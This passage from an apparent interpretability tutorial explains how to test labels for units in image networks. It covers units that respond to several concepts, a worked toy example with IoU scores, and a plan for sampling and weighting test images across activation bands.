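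This score did not correlate with established measures of autoencoder quality, such as sparsity, and those measures did not correlate with one another. People therefore can't necessarily explain a sparse latent. The test uses five images that strongly activate the latent and five random ones, so the score probably misses many labels that are too general. The score also depends on the captions. If they leave out texture, a latent that responds to texture will look unpredictable.

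### Units with several meanings

Sometimes no single label covers everything a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in the last group of layers in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow, skis and sleds, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A mask could correctly select the snow in one photograph and the dog in another. But the label "snow" wouldn't cover the dogs, and "winter animals" wouldn't cover a sled or a dog on a beach.

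The planted unit g = max(0, 0.8e + 0.6v), which responds to eyes (e) and wheels (v), shows how this can mislead a careful researcher. Suppose that 10 photographs out of 1,000 contain both an eye and a wheel, 90 contain only an eye, 90 contain only a wheel, and the other 810 contain neither. Suppose also that 110 of those 810 show another round object, such as a plate, which leaves the unit silent:

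| Label | Images that fit | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye and wheel together | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Eye | 100 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Round object | 300 | 190 | 0.63 |
| Eye or wheel | 190 | 190 | 1 |

The 10 strongest images all contain both an eye and a wheel, so the first label looks perfect if you see only those. "Round object" scores higher than "eye", although the unit doesn't respond to roundness. The highlight on each photograph could still be correct, because the mistake comes from assuming that the highlighted parts must have something in common.

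A researcher can avoid this by grouping the highlighted regions by appearance and testing each group's label separately before joining the labels with "or". A longer list of labels always fits the images it was based on at least as well as a shorter one, so each added label has to improve the score on new images.

Oikarinen and Weng instead use a weighted sum of concepts, which can represent one concept activating the unit more than another. On new photographs, predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of ResNet-50 units, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. They used different models to write the explanations and to test them, so that an error in one model would not automatically raise the score. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation, so the best of the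 three explanations misses much of what these units respond to.

In a weighted sum, each concept also adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. This can't describe the toy face unit exactly, because the second eye adds 8 only if the first is absent.

### Choosing the test images

A test should cover high, middle, low and zero activations, and the images that suggested the claim should not be among those that test it. Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of their photographs to form explanations, 10% to adjust settings and 20% for the final test. For a claim based on highlighted regions, the following plan would work:

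1. Split the images at random before looking at any activations. Put near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, in the same part.
2. Use the first part to set the boundaries between high, middle, low and zero activations. Highlight regions on active images from every band, and look for the same features in images where the unit is silent.
3. Write down the claim, including any separate meanings and known exceptions. It should also say how active the unit has to be to count as responding.
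4. Draw test images from every band of the final part. Ask people who can't see the activations to mark which images fit the claim.
5. Weight each band by its share of all the images, then compute IoU or F1. Report the results for each band as well.

Step 5 matters because strong activations are rare. Suppose the final part has 50,000 images and people mark 100 from each band for the claim "contains an eye":

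| Activation | Images in the band | Marked "eye", out of 100 | Estimated images with an eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 95 | 190 |
| Middle | 1,800 | 40 | 720 |
| Low | 8,000 | 10 | 800 |
| Zero | 40,000 | 2 | 800 |

Without weighting, 95 of the 147 marked images are in the high band, so 65% of eyes seem to activate the unit strongly and only 1% seem to leave it inactive. With weighting, about 8% activate it strongly and 32% leave it inactive.

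The zero band also needs the most images marked. Finding eyes in 2 of 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or about 100 to 2,800 silent images with an eye. Marking 1,000 images and finding eyes in 20 would narrow the range to about 500 to 1,200 images.

If the feature is too rare for this, the researcher can instead collect new images that contain it, such as images of eyes, and measure how many activate the unit. For a unit labelled "eye", it is also useful to test images that nearly fit the claim, such as buttons and plates. Gu and colleagues found that adding low-activation photographs to a latent's top examples also helps when forming the claim.

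The claim should predict which region of the image matters as well as how active the unit will be. On some of the new images, the researcher can mark the eye before running any explanation method, then hide it and compare the drop in activation with the drop from hiding control regions. If the unit is active on most images with eyes but stays active when the eyes are hidden, it may be responding to something that usually appears with them, such as a face.

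If the claim fails, the researcher can revise it, but the revised claim needs to be tested on new images. Otherwise, the images that prompted the revision would also be used as evidence for it.
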